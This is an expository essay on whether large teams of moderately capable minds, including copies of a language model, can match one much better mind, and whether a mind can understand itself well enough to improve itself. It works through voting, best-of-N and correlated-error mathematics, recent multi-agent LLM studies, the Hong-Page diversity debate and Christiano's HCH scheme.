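# Whether more minds can replace a better mind, and whether a mind can fully understand itself

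## What "more minds" and "understanding itself" mean

Two supposed limits on intelligence recur in discussions of how far artificial intelligence (AI) can go. The first is that a group of moderately capable reasoners, however large, may never match a single, much more capable one. The second is that perhaps no mind can fully understand itself, and a mind that cannot may be unable to design a better one. Both ideas apply to people as well as machines. People who serve on committees have wondered about the first, and philosophers were arguing about self-knowledge long before there were computers.

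AI makes both questions matter in practice, mostly because software is so easy to copy. A language model is a program that produces text. Its abilities are stored in billions of numbers, which a developer sets by training the program on enormous amounts of text. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as code and search. Training and running models takes computation ("compute"), and a laboratory that has trained one model can run as many copies as its compute allows. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that copies can include memory as well as code, so each copy, unlike a newly hired person, can start with everything the original has learned.

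The number of AI copies could become very large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows roughly tenfold a year. Computing power per dollar improves about 1.5 times, spending grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms do the same work with a third of the computation, which multiplies to 11.25. Ten more years at that rate would allow about ten billion AI instances for every one running today, more than the number of people alive. Almost anyone could then afford a run like the one OpenAI used to construct a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, called human brain power arguably the chief factor limiting the pace of civilisation. If that is right, the effect of so many copies depends largely on whether ten billion ordinary minds add the kind of brain power that limits that pace, or only add workers.

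### Good's argument and where it could break

I. J. Good made the classic case for a runaway in machine intelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. This process is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research.

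The first round of this argument is fairly strong. People designed the machine, and the machine is a better designer than people, so it should be able to design something better than itself. Later rounds also require each improvement in the designer to produce an improvement of similar size in the next design, which the philosopher David Chalmers named the "proportionality thesis". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares this to a nuclear pile, where everything depends on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron sets free. Below one, the reaction dies away. In the first pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, the figure was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the operators shut it down. Yudkowsky uses the comparison only to show that a small difference in returns can determine whether improvement dies away or grows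 explosively, and does not claim that minds behave like uranium.

Walsh (2016) raises a different doubt in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, which is that being good at a task is not the same as being good at improving at it. A system that learns to prove theorems may not be any good at inventing better learning algorithms. This objection applies to systems that are superhuman at many things but mediocre at AI research. Good's ultraintelligent machine is exempt because, by definition, it beats people at everything intellectual, including algorithm design.

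A limit on self-understanding would be an obstacle both to people designing the first such machine and to that machine designing a better one. Good thought that people would have to understand more about the brain, or about thought, before they could design the first. If they cannot understand themselves well enough, they will never build it this way. If they do build it, the machine faces the same difficulty, because it has to improve on a mind like its own. The AI researcher François Chollet and the writer Ted Chiang have both doubted, on partly different grounds, that a mind can bootstrap itself like this. Good expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and its behaviour to be "partly explicable", so he was not counting on full understanding.

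The limit on teams has a less obvious bearing on the argument, because it could count for or against an intelligence explosion. Good compared his machine with individuals, but laboratories design AI systems, and they draw on the work of a whole research field. If large teams can replace a better mind, a machine slightly cleverer than the cleverest human might still contribute less than thousands of human researchers. Yudkowsky describes a roughly similar position, tentatively ascribed to the economist Robin Hanson, in which no single AI contributes more than a small fraction of total progress. On the same assumption, though, a million copies of a merely competent researcher would be enough to start the explosion without Good's machine. If teams cannot replace a better mind, the copies would only speed up routine work, and the explosion would not start until someone built a better single mind.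 Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar than Good's comparison with individuals, using "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superhuman mind. EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines the first as a mind that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes the second as many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of "any current cognitive system". This standard is demanding because existing companies and scientific fields also count as cognitive systems. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines the third as a mind that is at least as fast as a human mind and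 "qualitatively much more intelligent". Below, the quality of a mind means how hard a problem one reasoner can solve, regardless of how fast it works or how many copies are running.

A chess club shows why one form may not turn into another. Suppose fifty club players of middling strength compete with one grandmaster. If the task is to comment on ten thousand school games by Friday, the club wins easily because the grandmaster runs out of time. In a single game against the grandmaster, the fifty can divide up the candidate moves and check them for blunders, so they should play better than their average member. But much of the grandmaster's advantage lies in judging which positions are worth reaching, and fifty people who misjudge a position in the same way do not correct one another. Giving one club player fifty times as long on the clock helps in a way that extra players cannot, since the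 player can use the result of one line of analysis to choose the next. But the player's judgment of the position at the end of each line is no better than before.

Vinge (1993) put the case about speed more bluntly in *Technological Singularity*: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" In a stock example about numbers, AISafety.info judges that ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity before anyone else had done so would probably fail, though Einstein succeeded. Both examples are intuitions, not evidence, and the one about dogs proves little about minds that can already read, write and learn mathematics. Adding minds does not add speed either, since no crowd, however large, will play great chess at one second a move.

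Speed ranks roughly above numbers. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, a collective needs a task that splits into parallel parts, has more communication overhead, and cannot finish any single piece of work as quickly as one fast mind could. So a fast mind should be able to do whatever a comparable collective can. A possible exception is that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but according to the summary, one fast system could adopt different approaches at different times.

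In principle, each of the three forms can do what the others can. A patient person with enough paper can carry out any computation step by step, including the program of a chess engine that beats every grandmaster, and a well-drilled crowd can do the same. The chess club lacks the program and the centuries it would take to run it by hand. A reader commenting on the AISafety.info article distinguishes minds that merely run in parallel from minds that someone has organised, and sees no reason why clever enough organisation could not make many human-level minds behave like one greater mind. It remains unclear who would devise that organisation, and whether devising it would be easier than solving the original problem.

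Bostrom says the three forms have different "direct reach" but the same "indirect reach": they are good at different tasks, but each could in time build the others. A team that cannot solve a problem may therefore still design a mind that can. The question about teams then becomes whether minds can understand themselves well enough to design a better one.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) rejects the contrast between one mind and many. It argues that human intelligence is already collective, and that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit, through language, writing and institutions, rather than from better individual brains. Its example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, so that the system was more intelligent than the scribe. This is a fair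 warning against treating "one mind" as a natural unit, since even Einstein worked with other people's mathematics. But grain accounting divides into small independent entries, so the example shows only that some collectives outdo all their members, which few people deny. It doesn't support the harder claim that a collective can outdo a much better single mind on a problem that resists division.

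### What "without limit" can mean

The claim that a team's power grows "without limit" can mean that output grows in proportion to the team's size, that it keeps growing but ever more slowly, or that each new member adds something, even if total output has a ceiling. The invented figures below show how much these readings differ, assuming that one copy of a model produces one unit of output.

| Copies | Output keeps pace | One more unit for each tenfold increase | Ceiling at 2 |
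|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 1.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 7 | 1.999999 |

Slow growth of the middle kind is logarithmic. In Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle" scenario, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Walsh illustrates a ceiling with a system that improves itself for ever, each time by half as much as before. If it starts at 1 and gains a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, the total approaches 2 but never reaches it. If the gains are instead a half, a third, a quarter and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but the total eventually passes any number, although it needs more than twelve thousand steps to pass 10. After two gains the totals are 1.75 and 1.83, so a few early measurements would hardly distinguish the two systems.

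The difference between a slow climb and a ceiling matters in practice because the inputs to AI are growing so fast. If compute rises tenfold a year and each tenfold rise adds one unit of capability, capability rises by one unit every year, whereas at a true ceiling more compute would add nothing. Genewein and colleagues point out that exponential growth in effective compute could yield linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between.

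A system that depends on its own improvements for further progress is in a worse position than one with growing outside supplies. In Yudkowsky's fizzle, a system invests an amount of work *w* in improving itself and gets back log(*w*). It then reinvests that return and gets log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first three returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. The returns almost stop growing after the second, even though the logarithm has no upper bound.

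A halving series can also limit the time growth takes while leaving the total unlimited. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) sets out an old argument that begins with computing speed doubling every two years of research. Once the researchers are themselves programs, they work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Hutter expects physics to rule out a true infinity. He also distinguishes this "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion, since the inhabitants of a simulated world may not notice any change if everything in it speeds up uniformly. Genewein and colleagues observe that growth in finite systems usually becomes S-shaped, so a process that looks unlimited at first can still level off.

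What one counts also matters. Walsh notes that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chess ratings are such a scale, since every 400 points between two players multiply the stronger one's odds by ten. The same club can also fit different readings at once. Its supply of comments on school games grows in step with its membership, while the strength of its best move on one board may level off early. Those who hold that no team can match a much better mind are making the ceiling claim about the hardest problem a team can solve, not about the volume of its work.

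### Four senses of "understanding itself"

Whether a mind can understand itself has no single answer, because the phrase covers at least four different achievements.

The most literal sense of understanding oneself is having a complete description of oneself. People don't have one, but for software this is routine. Genewein and colleagues say that perhaps the most distinctive feature of AI is that its full algorithmic description, its code, is available. An agent with access to the right files could read every number in the model it runs on, but it would then have only a very long list of numbers, much as a person with a printout of their genome has a very long list of letters.

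Self-prediction is a system's ability to compute what it will do before it does it. A chess player who wants to know which move they will choose after an hour's thought usually has no better method than to think for an hour, and by then they have already chosen the move. A contrary player who is told the prediction can also play a different move.

Someone might instead want to prove that their own reasoning is reliable, using the rules they already reason by to show that those rules never lead to a false conclusion. This is circular, because unsound rules might also yield a proof that they are sound. The logician Kurt Gödel made the difficulty precise in 1931, and people have tried to use his work to prove that artificial minds are impossible. The work does have implications for whether a machine can trust its successor, but they are much narrower.

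The remaining sense is the engineer's, in which understanding means having an explanation good enough to guide a redesign, even if it is partial and crude. A chess player who reviews a year of lost games, finds that most went wrong in the endgame, and studies endgames has learned something true about their own mind and used it to improve, without knowing what a single neuron was doing. The example is limited because the player gets better at chess without getting better at learning. As Walsh remarks, people find it much easier to improve at a particular task than at learning in general. A machine that redesigns its own learning process is attempting the harder of the two.

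Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. A laboratory can store every number in a model without knowing why the model gives the answers it does. The chess player with the endgame problem has a useful explanation but not a complete description. An engineer can make a program better at chess without being able to predict its next move. So a proof that self-prediction is impossible in general, or that no system of a certain kind can certify its own soundness, does not by itself rule out self-improvement.

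Software can also avoid part of the problem in a way people cannot. An AI system can pause a copy of itself, inspect it, alter one component and run it again to see what changes. The copy can be studied like any other object, although it is exactly as complicated as the system studying it. Good's argument requires only the engineer's kind of understanding, but requires it again in every round, for a mind more complicated than the last.

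## Many attempts and many votes on one problem

The simplest way to use more minds is to give each of them the whole problem. The team's answer is then either the best of its members' answers or a vote or average of them. For both methods, a short calculation shows how many weak attempts it takes to match one better attempt, and when no number of them is enough.

### Independent attempts

Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, and so fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* attempts are independent, so that one failure makes another no more likely, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

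1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1 in 100, a hundred attempts all fail about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.366), so the team succeeds about 63% of the time. If *p* is 1 in a million, a team making a hundred attempts has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and it would need a million attempts to reach 63%.

While *p* is small, a reasoner ten times as likely to succeed is worth ten attempts by the other. But *p* can fall very fast as problems get longer. If a problem has 50 steps that must all go right, a reasoner who gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in about 60% of attempts, while one who gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 0.5%. Matching one attempt by the better reasoner then takes about 180 attempts by the weaker one. At 200 steps it takes about 200 million. The weaker reasoner would do much better if someone checked each step before the next began, but such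 checking is already a way of dividing the work.

If *p* is zero, *n* makes no difference. A language model picks each piece of text at random, and in principle every possible text has some chance, so *p* is seldom exactly zero, but it can be so small that no computer could make enough attempts. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, state that as a team grows, the share of a set of problems it solves rises towards a limit, which is the share on which *p* is above zero.

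That limit assumes a verifier, a procedure that reliably tells a good answer from a bad one, such as a proof checker or a test suite. Without one, a team with a million answers, only one of them correct, is no better off than before. A mediocre verifier doesn't help much either. If it wrongly passes one bad answer in a thousand, then out of a million attempts at one-in-a-million odds, it will pass about one right answer and a thousand wrong ones, and the team still has to guess among them. The verifier has to be more reliable when correct answers are rarer.

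### The best of many attempts

Many tasks have no right answer, only better and worse ones. Here the team makes *N* attempts and keeps the best, a method called best-of-*N*. Suppose the scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which puts about two thirds of attempts within one σ of the mean. The chance that an attempt lands more than *t* standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly like e^(−*t*²/2), so about *N* · e^(−*t*²/2) of the attempts land that high. The best one sits roughly where this number has dropped to one. Setting it equal to one and solving for *t* gives √(2 ln *N*), and the expected best score is roughly

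μ + σ√(2 ln *N*).

The rule overshoots somewhat, because the tail of the normal distribution is really a little thinner than that.

| Attempts | Rule of thumb, in standard deviations above the mean | Actual expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

Going from a hundred attempts to a million takes 10,000 times as much work and adds 2.4 standard deviations. The gain has no ceiling, but it grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of attempts, which is slower than logarithmic growth.

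Suppose a better mind's average attempt is three standard deviations above the crowd's, with the same spread. The best of about 450 attempts by the weaker minds will, on average, be as good as a single attempt by the better mind. But the better mind can also try a hundred times, and its best attempt will then average about 5.5 standard deviations above the crowd's mean. To match that, the crowd needs about thirty million attempts, or 300,000 for each one the better mind makes.

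These figures depend heavily on the assumption that scores follow a normal curve. In some kinds of work, a few attempts are worth vastly more than all the others. If the chance of beating a given score falls only with the inverse square of that score, a hundred times as many attempts make the best one about ten times as good, a far larger gain than under a normal curve. On an exam with a top mark of 100, extra attempts soon add little because the best score is already near the maximum.

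### Votes and averages

A team without a verifier can vote. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem. As *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few* (Grim, Singer and colleagues) states it, if members are right more than half the time on average, a majority of them is right more often than one such member. If three independent members are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 members the majority is right 75% of the time, and with 101 about 98%.

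The theorem also works in reverse. When each member is right less than half the time, a larger team is more likely to be wrong. If each member is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three members is right 35.2% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 members is right about 2% of the time.

On questions with more than two possible answers, the right answer can be chosen with less than half the votes, because the most common answer wins. A team whose members are right only 30% of the time can still reach the right answer if their wrong answers are scattered, but not if 35% of them make the same mistake. As the team grows, its vote settles on whatever answer its members give most often. This is a serious drawback on hard problems, which are more or less the ones most people get wrong. Voting discards a right idea that only one member in a thousand has, whereas a good verifier would keep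 it.

When the answer is a number, the team can average its guesses. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite Francis Galton's 1907 report on fairgoers who guessed the weight of an ox. Their guesses varied widely, but the median was within 0.8% of the true weight. If errors are independent and centre on the true value, the average of *n* guesses has a typical error of σ/√*n*, where σ is the typical error of one guess, so averaging a hundred guesses cuts the typical error to a tenth. But if everyone guesses 20% too high, the average will also be 20% too high, however many guesses there are.

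### Shared mistakes

Real members are never fully independent. They have read the same books, or they are copies of the same program. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two members, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of an average of *n* errors adds up *n* separate variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances and divides the total by *n*²:

(*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²) / *n*² = σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

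An average of *m* independent errors has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective team size, the number of fully independent members that would do as well as the actual team:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

When ρ is 0.2, ten members have an effective size of 3.6, and a thousand have an effective size of just under 5. The effective size never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 5 here, however large *n* becomes.

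Even a small correlation between members can keep a crowd from matching a better mind. If members vote independently and each is right 55% of the time, a majority vote needs about 125 of them to match one member who is right 87% of the time. With a correlation of only 0.02, a crowd of any size is equivalent to at most 50 independent members, so by this reckoning it never reaches 87%.

Thirty copies of a model answering the same question afresh are independent in the same sense as thirty throws of one loaded die. No attempt influences another, so the formula for repeated attempts holds on any single question. But over many questions the copies tend to succeed and fail together, because they all have the same chance of success on a given question and that chance varies between questions. Fortuna and Bertalanič show that, for such a team, ρ simply measures how much the difficulty varies from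 question to question.

### Copies of one language model

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, trace the practice of sampling several answers from one model and voting on them to Wang and colleagues in 2023. They credit Brown and colleagues' *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) with establishing how results improve as independent attempts multiply. *More Agents Is All You Need* also appeared in 2024. The same year, Chen and colleagues explained why voting can improve at first and then get worse as attempts accumulate. More votes make the right answer more likely to win on easy questions and a wrong answer more likely to win on hard ones. Two studies from 2026 measured how soon the gains run out.

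The September study, by Fortuna and Bertalanič, uses the psychologist Ivan Steiner's 1972 classification of group tasks, which sorts them by how members' contributions combine. In a disjunctive task, one right answer is enough if the group recognises it. In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' estimates so that errors may cancel out. In an additive task, such as commenting on ten thousand school chess games, each member's work adds to the total. In a conjunctive task, the weakest member sets the result. In a discretionary task, the group decides how to combine its members' contributions.

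The experiments cover the disjunctive and compensatory types. Fortuna and Bertalanič took 13 freely downloadable models with 3 to 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), formed teams of up to 30 copies of each, and collected about 68 million answers. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of thirty was right on 54.4% of the problems. On competition mathematics, the figures were 29.7% and 47.1%. If every arithmetic problem had been equally hard, all thirty copies would have failed on only about three problems in a million. They all failed on nearly half, so *p* must have been at or near zero for a large share of the problems.

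Voting recovered almost none of the gain. Going from 2 copies to 30 raised the accuracy of the vote by 0.3 percentage points on GSM8K and by no more than 1.3 on any of the five tests. The correlation ρ averaged 0.78 across models and tests, and by the formula above thirty copies of a model counted as between 1.07 and 1.53 independent ones. (When copies could read one another's answers and revise, accuracy rose a good deal, but almost equally with one colleague or 29.)

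Averaging did little better. The compensatory task used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody has looked up. A single copy came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 31.6% of the time, and the average of thirty copies did so 33.4% of the time. At least one of the thirty was that close on 57.3% of the problems, but averaging doesn't identify which one. About 87% of the squared error came from mistakes that all copies of a model shared on each question, so averaging even infinitely many copies could have removed only about 13% of it. Some of the reference answers are unreliable. On 27% of the questions they differ from the models' median estimate by a factor of more than a thousand, and one gives an impossible number for a person's ancestors. Removing those questions raised the scores but left the pattern unchanged.

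The study probably understates what voting can do for current models. Its prompts had models answer before reasoning, which makes copies more alike. Two of the models reason first whatever the prompt, and their scores rose by 7.2 and 2.8 points when the vote grew from one copy to thirty, while the other models' scores changed by at most one point. All 13 models are also small by late-2026 standards. The ceiling will differ for other models, but the reason for it applies to any model, because a vote converges on the model's most common answer.

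Bertalanič and Fortuna's other study, from June, asks how effective team size changes as the team grows. Its name comes from Maximilien Ringelmann, whose work of 1913 gave its name to the tendency of people to contribute less each as their group gets larger. The law takes the formula for effective team size and lets the correlation itself shrink with the size of the team, as ρ = *cN*^(−β). The effective share of the team is then

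1 / (1 + *c*(*N* − 1)*N*^(−β)).

If β is 0, the effective size cannot exceed 1/*c*. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size grows without limit, roughly as *N*^β/*c*, but each new member adds less than the one before. If β is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the team's size.

The law fitted all 44 combinations of model, task and procedure that Bertalanič and Fortuna tried. When they fitted it only to teams of two, three and five copies of the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, it predicted the results for teams of seven to thirty with an average error of 5.5%, against 32% for a plain power law. When the copies read one another's answers, the ceilings were about 1.2 on two multiple-choice tests and 1.8 on GSM-Hard, a version of the arithmetic test with larger numbers. When the copies didn't read one another's answers, thirty of them gave as much variety on GSM-Hard as about six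 independent ones. Much of that variety was useless, though, because the copies gave different wrong answers. When the researchers counted only whether answers were right or wrong, every procedure had a hard ceiling.

A team with a low effective size can still do well, since a team whose members all answer correctly also has an effective size of one. This is partly why larger and stronger models in the study had lower ceilings. Fits to teams of thirty also can't establish what would happen with the billions of copies that the growth of compute might allow. If β really is zero, however, adding those copies would not improve the vote.

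### Diversity against ability

If copies of one mind share its mistakes, the obvious remedy is to recruit different minds. Hong and Page (2004) make the best-known case for this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between 20 of the top scorers and 20 picked at random. They argue that under certain conditions "diversity trumps ability" and the random 20 will do better.

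Their evidence begins with a simulation of a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A searcher has three step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 1, 4 and 11. It looks that many places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps helps. Teams of ten search in relay, each member starting where the last one got stuck. Over 50 trials, the ten best searchers averaged 92.56 and ten random ones averaged 94.53. The best searchers on a given ring have nearly the same step lengths, so they get stuck in the same places.

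Hong and Page also prove that random teams from a large enough pool beat teams of the best searchers with probability one. The theorem assumes that no searcher always finds the highest point, that wherever one gets stuck another in the pool can improve, and that there is a single best searcher. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of how this works. Four points *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* have values of ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Searcher 1 can go from *a* to *b* and from *c* to *d*, but gets stuck at *b*. Searcher 2 can only go from *b* to *c*, and Searcher 3 only from *a* to *b*. Searcher 1 does best alone, averaging 0.75 against 0.69 for each of the others. A hundred copies of Searcher 1 would still get stuck at *b*, but Searchers 1 and 2 together reach *d* from any starting point.

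The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem, once corrected to require that no two solutions have the same value, contains almost nothing beyond its assumptions. It assumes that the whole pool always succeeds and that the best member sometimes fails, so the pool wins. The probability theory only obscures this. Thompson illustrates the point with six searchers and a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every searcher at least once. If the die is thrown 10,000 times and only the best fifty picks are kept, all fifty will be copies of the best searcher. The "team of the best" is therefore one searcher repeated, and the theorem is no use to an employer, who can't hire clones. Software can be cloned, however, and the theorem describes fairly well what happens when a laboratory runs many copies of a program that always gets stuck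 in the same place.

Thompson also criticized the simulation. Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing step lengths position by position. When Thompson built teams with the highest possible diversity on that measure, they did worse than the median random team, and she concluded that the benefit came from randomness. Kuehn (2017) replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* that the mathematical criticisms were "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but found the point about randomness valuable. Singer (2019) argued in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* that diversity does explain the benefit and should be measured more carefully.

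Grim and colleagues count how many different step lengths a team has among its members, which seems to be a better measure of diversity. The searchers (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) differ in every position, so they count as maximally diverse on Hong and Page's measure, although they use the same three steps. Teams that repeated as few steps as possible beat random teams in all of Grim and colleagues' tests. The defenders have the stronger case on this narrower point. The theorem is valid and close to trivial, and the simulation's effect is real. Random teams won 97.6% of 1,000 runs when Grim and colleagues repeated the simulation.

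The more damaging finding, from Grim and colleagues, is that a searcher's score on one purely random ring barely predicts its score on another (the correlation is 0.16), so the "best" searchers are mostly the luckiest. When they smoothed the landscape slightly, so that neighbouring points had similar values, the correlation rose to 0.89, and with somewhat more smoothing teams of the best began to win. Giving searchers a wider choice of step lengths returned the advantage to random teams. When all members searched at once from the best point found so far, mixed teams of strong and random searchers did best. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that the models can't reliably show when diversity beats ability, though it sometimes may.

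The original simulation is of little use anyway for judging whether many minds can replace one much better mind. Its searchers all work in the same way, and in the single run that Hong and Page report in detail, the best scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. Diversity therefore made up for a difference of only three points. Thompson notes that a program able to check all 2,000 points would find the top every time, and no team of the limited searchers could beat it.

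### Mixed teams of models

Mixing different language models raises the ceiling. In the Ringelmann study, teams drawn from three model families had ceilings of about 1.9, 2.9 and 1.8 effective members on the three tests, compared with 1.2, 1.8 and 1.2 for copies of one model. β stayed at about zero, so mixing models did not remove the ceiling, although Bertalanič and Fortuna describe the result as an escape from the hard ceiling.

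Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that a team of two diverse members can match a team of sixteen identical ones. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. Sixteen copies of one model with the same instructions scored 65.3% by voting. Two members that differed in both model and assigned role, such as mathematician or logician, scored 67.7%. Teams that varied only the model needed four members to pass 65.3%, and teams that varied only the roles needed eight. The best score at any team size was 76.9% for teams mixed in both ways, compared with 65.5% for teams of identical members.

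However, the 65.3% is an average over three teams, one for each model, so the comparison doesn't show that the pair would beat sixteen copies of the best model. Some of the gain may also come from better instructions. In an extra test on formal logic, identical copies of GPT-5 mini scored between 0 and 6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Varied roles raised this to between 35 and 55%. An initial score so far below chance suggests that the model was giving its answers in a form the scoring couldn't read, and that the new instructions happened to fix this.

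Fortuna and Bertalanič compared mixed teams with their strongest member. They chose the best combination of five models on half of the right-or-wrong questions and tested it on the other half. The team scored 83.2%, which was 22 points above its members' average but 3.6 points below its strongest member. A team of five weaker models of similar size scored 7.8 points above its members' average and 2.5 points below its strongest member. This second team beat all its members only on the Fermi problems. Its averaged estimate was typically off by a factor of about 28, compared with about 63 for its best member, because the models erred in partly different directions.

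Equal votes are a poor way to combine members of unequal ability, and Fortuna and Bertalanič acknowledge that weighted votes should do better. On yes-or-no questions with independent errors, the ideal weight is the logarithm of a member's odds of being right. A member who is right 87% of the time gets a weight of 1.90, and one who is right 55% of the time gets 0.20. Four of the weaker members have a combined weight of 0.80, so even when all four disagree with the strong member, the team does best to adopt the strong member's answer.

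## Dividing a hard problem among weaker minds

Repeated attempts and votes help only when some members have a fair chance of solving the whole problem. A team can also divide the problem so that each member has to solve only a small part. If every hard problem splits into parts that an ordinary mind can manage, enough well-organised ordinary minds can work out anything a better mind can, and the better mind is only faster and uses fewer resources.

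### Can people explain everything?

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. He showed that one such machine can imitate any other if someone writes the other machine's rules on its tape. That is why a patient person could run a chess engine by hand, and if thinking is a kind of computation, that person could also carry out a genius's thinking by hand.

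The physicist David Deutsch extends this from computing to understanding. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes passages from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* in which he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees suspects that human brains cannot understand some parts of reality, much as a chimpanzee's brain cannot understand quantum theory. Deutsch replies that if the limit is speed or memory, computers can remove it, as pencil and paper already have. If no added hardware could remove it, he argues, then Rees must think that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers close to believing in the supernatural.

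Deutsch repeated the argument in a 2022 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*. If some concept required a special piece of brain that people lack, a computer could calculate the signals that piece would send to the rest of the brain and send them instead. He also held that adults who cannot total a bank deposit slip could learn quantum computing, unless they have brain damage, although they might have to absorb much of a culture first. The claim sets no time limit, so what people could explain in this sense includes a great deal that they never will. Deutsch's own example is an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin and has a brain capable of it, but never will because he doesn't want to go through the process of learning it.

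Turing's theorem is about computing, and Deutsch's extension of it to understanding is a conjecture. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that at kindergarten age they could have learned every symbol manipulation in Boolean logic without knowing what any of it was for. If they had forgotten a rule, they could not have worked it out again and might not have noticed it was missing.

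In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that property or theory. Rats' minds are closed to some things that monkeys can grasp, and monkeys' minds are closed to some things that people can. McGinn sees no reason why people should be an exception, and he thinks their minds are closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness. People can observe their experiences by looking inward, but not the link, and when they examine the brain they find only matter arranged in space. He still considers the link an ordinary part of nature, which a different kind of mind might easily understand.

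Neither side has a decisive example. People have learned to reason about curved spacetime and quantum states, for which evolution hardly prepared them, and this supports Deutsch. But nobody can list the theories that people are unable to conceive, so a long record of success is weaker evidence than it seems. If McGinn is right about some problem, adding people won't help, because they all have the same blind spot. A team might still produce the answer by following rules that none of its members understood, if somebody else supplied the rules.

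### A tree of copies

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a scheme for dividing a problem among copies of one person. A person, Hugh, has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The copies share no memory, and each sees only the question it is given and the answers to the questions it asks.

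Suppose somebody asks Hugh whether the books in his town library contain more words than there are seconds in an eighty-year life. Hugh asks one copy for the number of seconds and another for the number of words. The first copy asks two more how many seconds are in a day (86,400) and how many days are in eighty years (29,220), multiplies the answers, and reports about 2.52 billion. The second asks another two how many books the library holds (50,000) and how many words a typical book has (80,000), and reports 4 billion. Hugh answers that the library has more words. The four copies at the bottom did not know the original question.

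A tree like this with ten levels and ten questions per copy has 1,111,111,111 copies, and if each works for a day, the tree does about three million years of work. Optimists have guessed that a tree of this size could work out general relativity even if no copy started out knowing calculus. The work takes about ten days if each copy can ask its ten questions at once, but the full three million years if each question depends on the answer to the one before, because then only one copy can work at a time.

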